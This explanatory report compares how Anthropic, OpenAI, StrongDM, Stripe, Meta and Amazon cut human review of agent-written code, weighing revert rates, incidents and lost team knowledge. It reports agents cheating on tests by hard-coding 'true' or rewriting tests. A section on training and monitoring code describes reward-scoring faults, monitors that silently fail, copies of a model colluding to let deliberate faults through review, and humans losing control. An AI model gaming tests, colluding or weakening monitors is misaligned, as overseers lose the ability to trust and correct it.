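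Classifier mistakes are especially harmful because no human reads a dangerous change that is placed in the lowest tier. Dangerous changes can also look routine. Anthropic gives the example of a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have stopped users from logging in. The automated reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterward that they would not have caught it alone. This is a good argument for having an automated reviewer read every change, including those the classifier considers safe.

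An approved change enters a merge queue, which runs the checks again on the latest version of the code with the change applied. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. The new setting then goes behind a flag, a switch that controls who has the feature. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the latest version, then users on the slower, stable version. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, revert the change or fix it with another change.

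### Fewer reverts per change

The team wants most PRs to merge with at most one human in the loop, with no increase in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so an engineer who gives Claude a task and merges the result meets this goal even if no colleague sees the code.

To measure how people's time is used, the team tracks approvals per PR, written human comments and how long each PR waits for a person. It counts time spent repairing bad code as well as reviewing, so by this measure, cutting review would save no time if it added as many hours of repairs.

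From June to September, merged PRs in Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts could still have risen. For example, if the team merged 1,000 PRs in June and reverted 5% of them, it would have had 50 reverts. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it would have had 60.

The fall in the reverted share is a good result, and it makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. It is weaker evidence that human review had become unnecessary, because Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code and Anthropic released new models in June, July and September. If those models made fewer mistakes, the reverted share would have fallen under the old review process too.

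The later layers also keep the revert rate down without preventing faults. When the team disables a broken feature by turning off its flag, the change that added it stays merged. Fixing a fault with a new change doesn't count as a revert either. If engineers relied more on flags and quick fixes over the summer, the revert rate would have fallen even with as many faults as before. The team also uses incident rates as a limit, and these are harder to lower this way because a fault that disrupts users is an incident however the team fixes it.

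### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on past bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. It found that Claude would have stopped about a third of them before production if it had reviewed every change. All of these bugs had escaped whatever checks existed at the time, so catching a third would have been a real improvement.

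The result supports adding an automated reviewer to human review. It does not show what happens when one replaces the other, because the sample excludes every bug that people caught before it could cause an incident. Suppose 100 serious bugs enter the code, and human reviewers catch 40. An automated reviewer that finds a third of the other 60 raises the total to 60. If the people then stop reviewing, the total depends on how many of their 40 the automated reviewer also finds:

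| Review | Bugs people used to catch | Bugs people used to miss | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| People and Claude | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Claude only, if it finds 90% of the 40 | 36 | 20 | 56 |
| Claude only, if it finds half of the 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If this share is 90%, the company loses little by removing people from review, but if it is half, the company is in the same position as before it had an automated reviewer. The gradual approach Wu described should in principle let the company measure the share for each group of files.

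The analysis is also several months old, and Claude has improved since. According to paddo, the Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test for its reviewer and rejects any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. This should stop the reviewer from missing the same bug again, but it helps less with kinds of fault that haven't yet caused an incident.

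According to figures from its launch in March, the automated reviewer reported problems in 84% of Anthropic's PRs with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 each, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the rate of false alarms could be higher because findings that engineers ignore also go unmarked.

### Claude in every reviewing role

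The main outside criticism is that the writer, the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude. A programmer who blogs as paddo praises the process but argues that five copies of Claude share any blind spot that one has. In one of paddo's tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four attempts at a change, while Google's Gemini passed them every time.

Records from paddo's own projects show a similar pattern. Between September 20 and October 27, models from other companies did 51 reviews of code that Claude had already reviewed, sometimes several of the same change. In 45 of these reviews, they found at least one bug that Claude checked and accepted as real, and in 29 they found a serious one. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files. About a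 quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. A single large PR accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, Claude reviewed at only medium effort, and some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews. More fundamentally, paddo did not compare these results with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs. In Yang and colleagues' larger test, three reviews by one model found about as many bugs as one review from each of three models.

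Anthropic could find out whether the criticism is right about its own code by adding another company's model to the retrospective on past incidents. The criticism would be right if that model caught many of the two thirds that Claude missed and a second pass by Claude did not. Anthropic might still hesitate to send its code to a competitor's model, but most of its customers would not be sending theirs to a competitor.

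### Who still understands the code

Code review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team, as Wang acknowledges. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani writes that teams used to learn how a system fits together by reading each other's diffs, mostly without intending to. A process that aims to have at most one person look at each change removes most of that reading.

According to InfoQ, the team believes that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, which is normal for a large system. InfoQ's headline goes further and has Anthropic saying that nobody needs one. Repairs depend more on whether somebody understands each part. Code owners probably understand the core of Claude Code, but there may be nobody who understands the outer layers that Claude writes and reviews. InfoQ also reports that the team acknowledges a control it does not yet have, so the team doesn't present the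 process as finished.

The team has some replacements for what people used to learn by reading code. For a complex PR, an engineer may have Claude produce a page that explains the change to the other reviewers. The team also follows the principle "You land it, you own it", which gives whoever merges a change a reason to understand it. The principle is easy to apply when an engineer starts the task, but when Claude Tag starts one from a bug report, the team has to decide who owns the change.

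Agents also take over work that used to teach authors about their own changes. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents on the Claude Code team that respond to reviewers' findings, so the PR has often been revised once by the time its author returns. Osmani finds this more productive and enjoyable because he is interrupted less. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who had to resolve their own errors learned more, and an author whose agent handles every failed test and comment has fewer errors to learn from.

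Some staff have noticed downsides to working with Claude. One employee told colleagues that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another had written no code for about five months but called the change an adventure. A third missed the small favors engineers used to ask of one another, each of which created "a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster, but a colleague who answers a question also learns what the other person is working on.

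Anthropic selected these remarks for publication from internal discussions up to May 2026, so they do not show how many employees feel this way. They are more useful as a description of the problem. The first employee was comfortable while the systems worked and discovered what they did not understand only during a failure.

### The same process as a product

Anthropic sells much of this process, so it benefits when other companies believe that automated review works. But if it failed, Anthropic's own engineers would have to repair the damage. Five weeks after the post on the Claude Code team, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could review PRs, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows.

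Claude Ship consists of three agents. Code Review looks for bugs, PR Steward handles failed checks and comments, and Claude Approvals applies the team's rules about who must approve a change. An engineer can also run the /ship command, which opens a PR, has Claude review it, fixes the issues Claude judges valid, and watches the PR for up to seven days. The command won't commit pending changes to files that set the rules for agents, so the engineer has to commit those herself.

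In Claude Approvals, a team writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code. Billing code might need two approvals, and sample data for tests might need one after the automated review passes. Rules can also depend on the number of changed lines or on a classifier's judgment of the risk. If several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies.

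The software vendor Unless, in *Approval is not oversight* (2026), argues that people learn to click through requests, and that a limit someone sets in advance is better protection. A policy file is a limit of this kind, but it protects a team only if the settings do what the team thinks they do. Anthropic warns customers of several ways a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

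- GitHub does not treat the approval check as a requirement, so a failed check blocks nothing.
- The policy asks for one person, and the author counts as that person.
- GitHub requires one approval and accepts Claude's.
- A rule lets Claude approve but does not require a review first, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

The last case is automated rubber-stamping, and the record would show a normal approval. A team can first run its policy in "observe mode", which displays each decision without enforcing it. Comparing those decisions with human reviewers' decisions on the same PRs would be an easy way to find such gaps.

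A customer who copies only the Claude Code team's approval rules gets less protection than the team, which also has flags, a staged release, tests made from its own incidents, and employees across the company who use each feature before the public does. Anthropic's general advice is therefore more cautious than its own practice. Its *ai in the pr review loop* tells customers to require a code owner's approval and to have people consider whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable.

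Cost is another difference. At launch, customers paid an average of $15 to $25 per automated review. At that price, 500 PRs a week would cost a company $7,500 to $12,500. That may be less than the cost of the engineers' time, but it is a large new expense for a small firm.

### Code that trains or monitors AI models

Most of the public information about the October process concerns Claude Code, an application for programmers. If a button in it stops working, users complain and the team turns off a flag. Anthropic's engineers also write code that trains new models and code that monitors models' behavior, and the research jobs that use the monorepo also depend on its code. Faults in such code can be much harder to notice and undo.

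A faulty change to the program that scores a model's answers during training could make it give full marks to some answers that only look correct. The training run would still finish, the scores would go up, and the model would learn to produce more answers of that kind. Rollback, the safeguard meant to catch whatever the others miss, would come too late because reverting the change fixes the scoring program but not the trained model. Anthropic would have to notice the behavior, trace it to the fault and train the model again.

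A monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a program checks agents' sessions for dangerous actions, and a code change makes it skip very long ones. It then raises fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement. The people it protects don't see it working, so nobody complains. Claude Code has this problem to some extent too, because it includes the automated check that blocks dangerous commands.

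Anthropic also has a feedback loop that ordinary software companies don't. Claude writes most of the code and reviews it, and some of that code shapes the next Claude, which then takes over both jobs. A fault that makes the next model slightly worse at noticing a certain kind of mistake would make similar faults more likely to pass review. Anthropic raises a version of this danger, writing that the rare misalignment in today's models (behavior that departs from what their developers intend) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control of them.

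Misalignment would also undermine automated review's assumption that the writer and the reviewer are both trying to get the code right. If a model ever inserted a fault on purpose, another copy of it might deliberately let the fault through, and adding more copies would not help. Nothing in Anthropic's published figures suggests that this has happened there, but reverts and incidents would be poor ways to detect it, because a deliberate fault in a monitor would be designed to cause neither.

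A low revert rate in Claude Code is therefore a weak reason to read less of the code that trains or monitors models. For that code, a company has better reasons to keep a human reviewer who did not write the change, add a reviewer from a different model family, and plant known faults to test whether the monitors still catch them. Merges per day don't show whether a company does these things. It would be far more informative to publish the share of this code that someone other than its author has read, separately from the share for product code.

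## OpenAI and other firms that have cut routine human review

Anthropic sorts changes by risk and still has people read the most critical ones. A product team at OpenAI has made human review optional for every change, and a team at the security company StrongDM has banned it. The payments company Stripe merges more than a thousand agent-written pull requests a week, but people review all of them. Meta has built a system that merges low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers.

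| Firm | People involved | Changes | Human review before a merge | Results given on faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (one product) | 3 engineers, later 7 | About 1,500 PRs in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day | Optional | None |
| StrongDM (AI team) | 3 | Not given | Banned | None |
| Stripe | Not given | Over 1,300 agent-written PRs a week | Required | None |
| Meta | Many teams | 331,720 changes merged by the system | Not required if the system approves | Revert and incident rates |

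### A product at OpenAI with no human-written code

In late August 2025, a team at OpenAI started an empty repository and decided that Codex would write everything in it. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that the repository held about a million lines five months later, and estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product.

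A million lines across 1,500 PRs averages about 670 lines per PR, so an engineer with 3.5 PRs a day would have had to read more than 2,300 lines. At the Cisco pace of 400 lines an hour, that would take nearly six hours a day.

Engineers describe a task and let Codex open the PR. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve it. It can also start the product, click through it, read its logs, and record videos before and after fixing a bug. Agents often merge the PR themselves. Lopopolo said in an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that most human review now happens after the merge.

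At first, the agent that wrote the code accepted every review comment, and some reviews never ended. The team then told the reviewing agents to favor merging and leave out minor problems, and let the writing agent reject or postpone their comments. These changes helped reviews finish but may have let more faults through. Lopopolo gives no figures on that.

The team tries to turn each fault into a rule. For example, when a missing time limit on a network call set off an alarm, Lopopolo could have Codex add the limit and also change the team's documentation to require one on every network call. Agents read that documentation before they write or review code. This is an advantage over ordinary review, where a human reviewer's comment normally improves only one PR, but it works only for kinds of fault that someone has already noticed.

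Agents also copy bad patterns already in the code. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", until they wrote down their standards and had Codex look for violations on a schedule. They can review most of the resulting PRs in under a minute.

Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that each engineer was producing 70 PRs a week by June, up from 3.5 a week. OpenAI's own figure for the earlier rate was 3.5 a day, so the increase was probably about fourfold, not twentyfold. Seventy PRs a week is 14 per working day, and reviewing each for half an hour would take seven hours.

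Lopopolo also told Tessl that a teammate had replaced a whole component of the product while he was using it, which he found "shocking". The replacement did not interrupt his work, which is a good sign for the software, but the episode means that even the engineer who started the project did not know what was in it.

OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits when other companies copy this approach. Even so, Lopopolo writes that nobody knows yet how well the design of such a product will stay coherent over years, and that other teams should not expect the same results without a similar investment in tools.

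### StrongDM's ban on reading code

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. Its three-person AI team, founded in July 2025, does not allow people to write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that ordinary tests were not enough to replace human review, because agents cheated on them. An agent could pass a narrow test with code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to match its code.

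The team therefore writes scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. An AI model judges whether each run of the software would have satisfied the user:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

This suits software that contains AI and may behave differently each time, but it doesn't distinguish minor failures from dangerous ones. If 990 of 1,000 runs succeed, satisfaction is 99% whether the other ten produced an awkward message or gave a former employee access to the payroll. For software that controls access, the team would need to count dangerous failures separately.

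To run thousands of scenarios an hour, StrongDM's AI team had agents build working copies of services such as Slack and Okta, which manages employees' logins. The team can use these copies to safely test failures that it could never cause on the real services. But a copy may be wrong in the same way as the code that uses it, since agents wrote both. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, relays that the team reduces this risk by requiring each copy to work with the public software that programmers already use to connect to the real service.

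Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed, but he was surprised to see security software built this way. He also questioned the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. The team has released some of its code, so outsiders can judge the quality of that code, but it has not said how often its software fails in use.

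### A thousand agent-written changes a week at Stripe

Stripe's background agents, called minions, usually start from a Slack message and deliver a finished change without human help. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the engineer who requested the change looks at it first and either asks for corrections or opens a PR, which a second engineer then reviews.

Stripe's code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year, so the company has more to lose from a bad merge than OpenAI does with an internal product. Stripe has more than three million automated tests and runs a relevant selection of them on each change. An agent gets at most two attempts at these tests, because Stripe found that further rounds brought little improvement.

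Stripe can staff these two checks partly because its volume is modest for a large company. If OpenAI's team still had seven engineers in June, it was producing about 490 PRs a week, more than a third of the 1,300 produced by all of Stripe's minions. If each of Stripe's two checks takes 15 minutes, 1,300 PRs need 650 hours of review a week, or about 16 full-time engineers. Ten times as many PRs would need about 160 engineers. Stripe has shown that a company can merge many agent-written changes and still require human review, but it has not published how closely reviewers read the changes or how many faults they catch.

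### Meta's system for low-risk changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. In a year, changes per developer at Meta rose by 51%, and significant lines per human-merged change rose by 106%. Some large groups had thousands of changes awaiting review.

Meta's system, RADAR, first excludes certain code, such as code covered by financial reporting law. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. AI-written changes from sources with a good safety record can continue if they are in the safest 50%, while the default cutoff for human-written changes is the safest 5%. Finally, an AI reviewer approves the code only if every part belongs to a category Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code, and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

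Meta's AI tool for routine maintenance can merge a type of change only if that type has caused no incidents in the past 60 days and engineers have seldom reverted or rejected it. Approved changes wait for a set time before they merge, so a person can still stop them.

RADAR's changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes, but much of the difference comes from selecting safe changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10,000 changes cause 100 incidents, the 1,000 flagged changes cause 60 and the other 9,000 cause 40. The unflagged changes then have about a thirteenth of the incident rate of the flagged ones, even if people review both groups the same way.

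The rates also cover all 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not merge. If nobody else merged those either, the revert rate per merged change would be about half the rate for other changes, rather than a third.

The expert judgment in a footnote may be better evidence for automation. Meta's specialists examined every incident by hand and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote is loosely worded. Adams and colleagues could have added stronger evidence by comparing results before and after Meta raised one limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. They report only revert and incident rates for the two periods combined, which would hide any increase in faults after the limit rose.

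### Whether people should read the code

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, and Brian Houck of DX, which studies developer productivity, disagreed on a panel and later in writing about how a team should learn its own code. Both would automate routine checks and keep human review for risky changes.

Houck argues in DX's newsletter, Engineering Enablement, that review is how one engineer's understanding gradually becomes the team's. Each decision to skip a review may be reasonable, he writes, but many of them can add up to removing one of the main ways a team learns. He thinks companies should measure whether junior engineers are learning and whether knowledge of the design is spreading, as well as how fast changes merge.

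Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, replies that teams use review for too many purposes, and that it comes too late for most of them. By the time a reviewer suggests a different design, someone has already built the first one. She thinks engineers need to understand "systems, not diffs", and would have them discuss alternatives before the work starts, learn from one another by working in pairs, and write automated checks for important design rules. People would then review only exceptional changes, such as those that affect security or that the team feels unsure about.

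Records from the company that doubled its output support part of her argument. The median reviewer there wrote only about three reviews with comments a month, so requiring approval did not create much discussion. A team with an hour to spend on shared understanding may well learn more from discussing the design than from a dozen approvals without comments.

The best reply to Laycock is that these earlier conversations may not happen. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 44% of respondents said authors now discuss design with them in advance less than before AI-assisted coding, while 20% disagreed. Agents also make decisions after those conversations end. The online shop's engineers could agree that gift cards are exempt from tax without knowing that an agent would put the cards on a list that later agents misread. Someone has to read the change, or at least a good description of it, to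 discover that decision.

People also disagree about how to catch faults. Automated tests check the 200th change of the day as reliably as the first, while human reviewers get tired, and a staged release limits a fault to a few users. But tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and a staged release helps only if the fault causes visible trouble. Even a quick rollback can't recover a customer's private data once a stranger has downloaded it.

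Armin Ronacher's argument in *The Final Bottleneck* is mainly about responsibility. He expects the best available AI to have already checked any change that reaches a person, so the person will add little by searching for bugs. But he believes a machine can never be accountable, so people have to understand what it produces. He therefore favors limiting incoming work to what people can absorb.

He also describes a possible way out. When textile production moved into factories, responsibility for bad cloth passed from individual weavers to the factory, which replaced the cloth. A software company could likewise fix faults and compensate customers even if none of its employees had read the code. This works when the company can find the fault and repair the harm, but it works badly for software that guards medical records or bank accounts, where customers may want to know who checked it before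 anything went wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises this problem about StrongDM's rules and argues that existing regulation is not ready for it.

Limiting the number of changes also delays bug fixes. If agents can fix 50 known bugs overnight and the team can read only ten of the fixes, the other 40 bugs stay in the product. A limit makes more sense for new features, which customers can usually wait for. Ronacher admits he does not know what should happen if the pace keeps rising.

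Even strong supporters of not reading code usually make exceptions. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) tells readers to stop reading diffs but exempts critical infrastructure and code that could endanger lives. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from the software security group OWASP and the Debian operating system project require human review of every PR. So for most companies, the practical disagreement is about how much code counts as critical.

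### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon reportedly tightened approval of AI-assisted changes after failures involving AI. In March 2026, its shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and many customers could not pay or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, then asked staff to attend a meeting about recent incidents. His briefing note reportedly said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

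*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a rule. The two sides also disagree about an earlier disruption, in December 2025, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times, as cited by The Stack, quoted a senior employee who said engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

| Question | Financial Times's reporting | Amazon's account |
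|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the retail incidents? | An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Did junior engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes? | Yes | No |
| What caused the December disruption at AWS? | An AI agent's error | A person's mistake in setting access permissions |
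| Was there a second AI-related outage at AWS? | Yes, according to the employee | No |

Fortune (2026) adds that the Financial Times saw both versions and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the retail meeting. Amazon may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a mistake. It sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their part. But the newspaper's account rests on internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon says the newspaper has corrected some of its claims.

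Amazon acknowledges that in one retail incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. It calls this a user error and says the cause was unrelated to AI, which understates the tool's role. The incident involved no AI-written code, so reviewing such code would not have prevented it. It is better evidence of the danger of relying on an agent to explain a system whose documentation is out of date.

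Amazon also confirms that it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems after the December disruption, which it describes as small. NDTV cites a Business Insider report on a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important retail systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deployment. The reported reset is compatible with Amazon's denial if it covered all changes, whether or not anyone had used AI.

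A senior sign-off rule would be hard to sustain. Suppose one senior engineer approves changes for ten colleagues who each submit three a day. At 15 minutes per change, the approvals would take seven and a half hours a day. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes also gives engineers a reason not to mention that they used AI.

### Why published successes are a selected sample

Companies are more likely to describe their experiments when the results are good. Suppose 100 teams stop reading their agents' code, and 30 are pleased with the result while 70 regret it. If half of the pleased teams write about it and only two of the others do, the public will see 15 successes and two failures. Readers would think the approach nearly always works, even though it failed for most of the teams.

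News coverage of failures is also selective. Reporters write about an outage that stops thousands of people from shopping, but not about the changes that merged without trouble that week, so Amazon's outages are weak evidence of how often AI-assisted changes fail.

The teams at OpenAI and StrongDM also had unusual advantages. Both were small groups of enthusiastic engineers with large AI budgets, working on new products that they could design around agents. A bank with 20-year-old code would have to build similar tests and documentation for a system that few of its employees fully understand. The first accounts of the two projects appeared only five to seven months after they began, when the people who had planned each product were still there to explain it.
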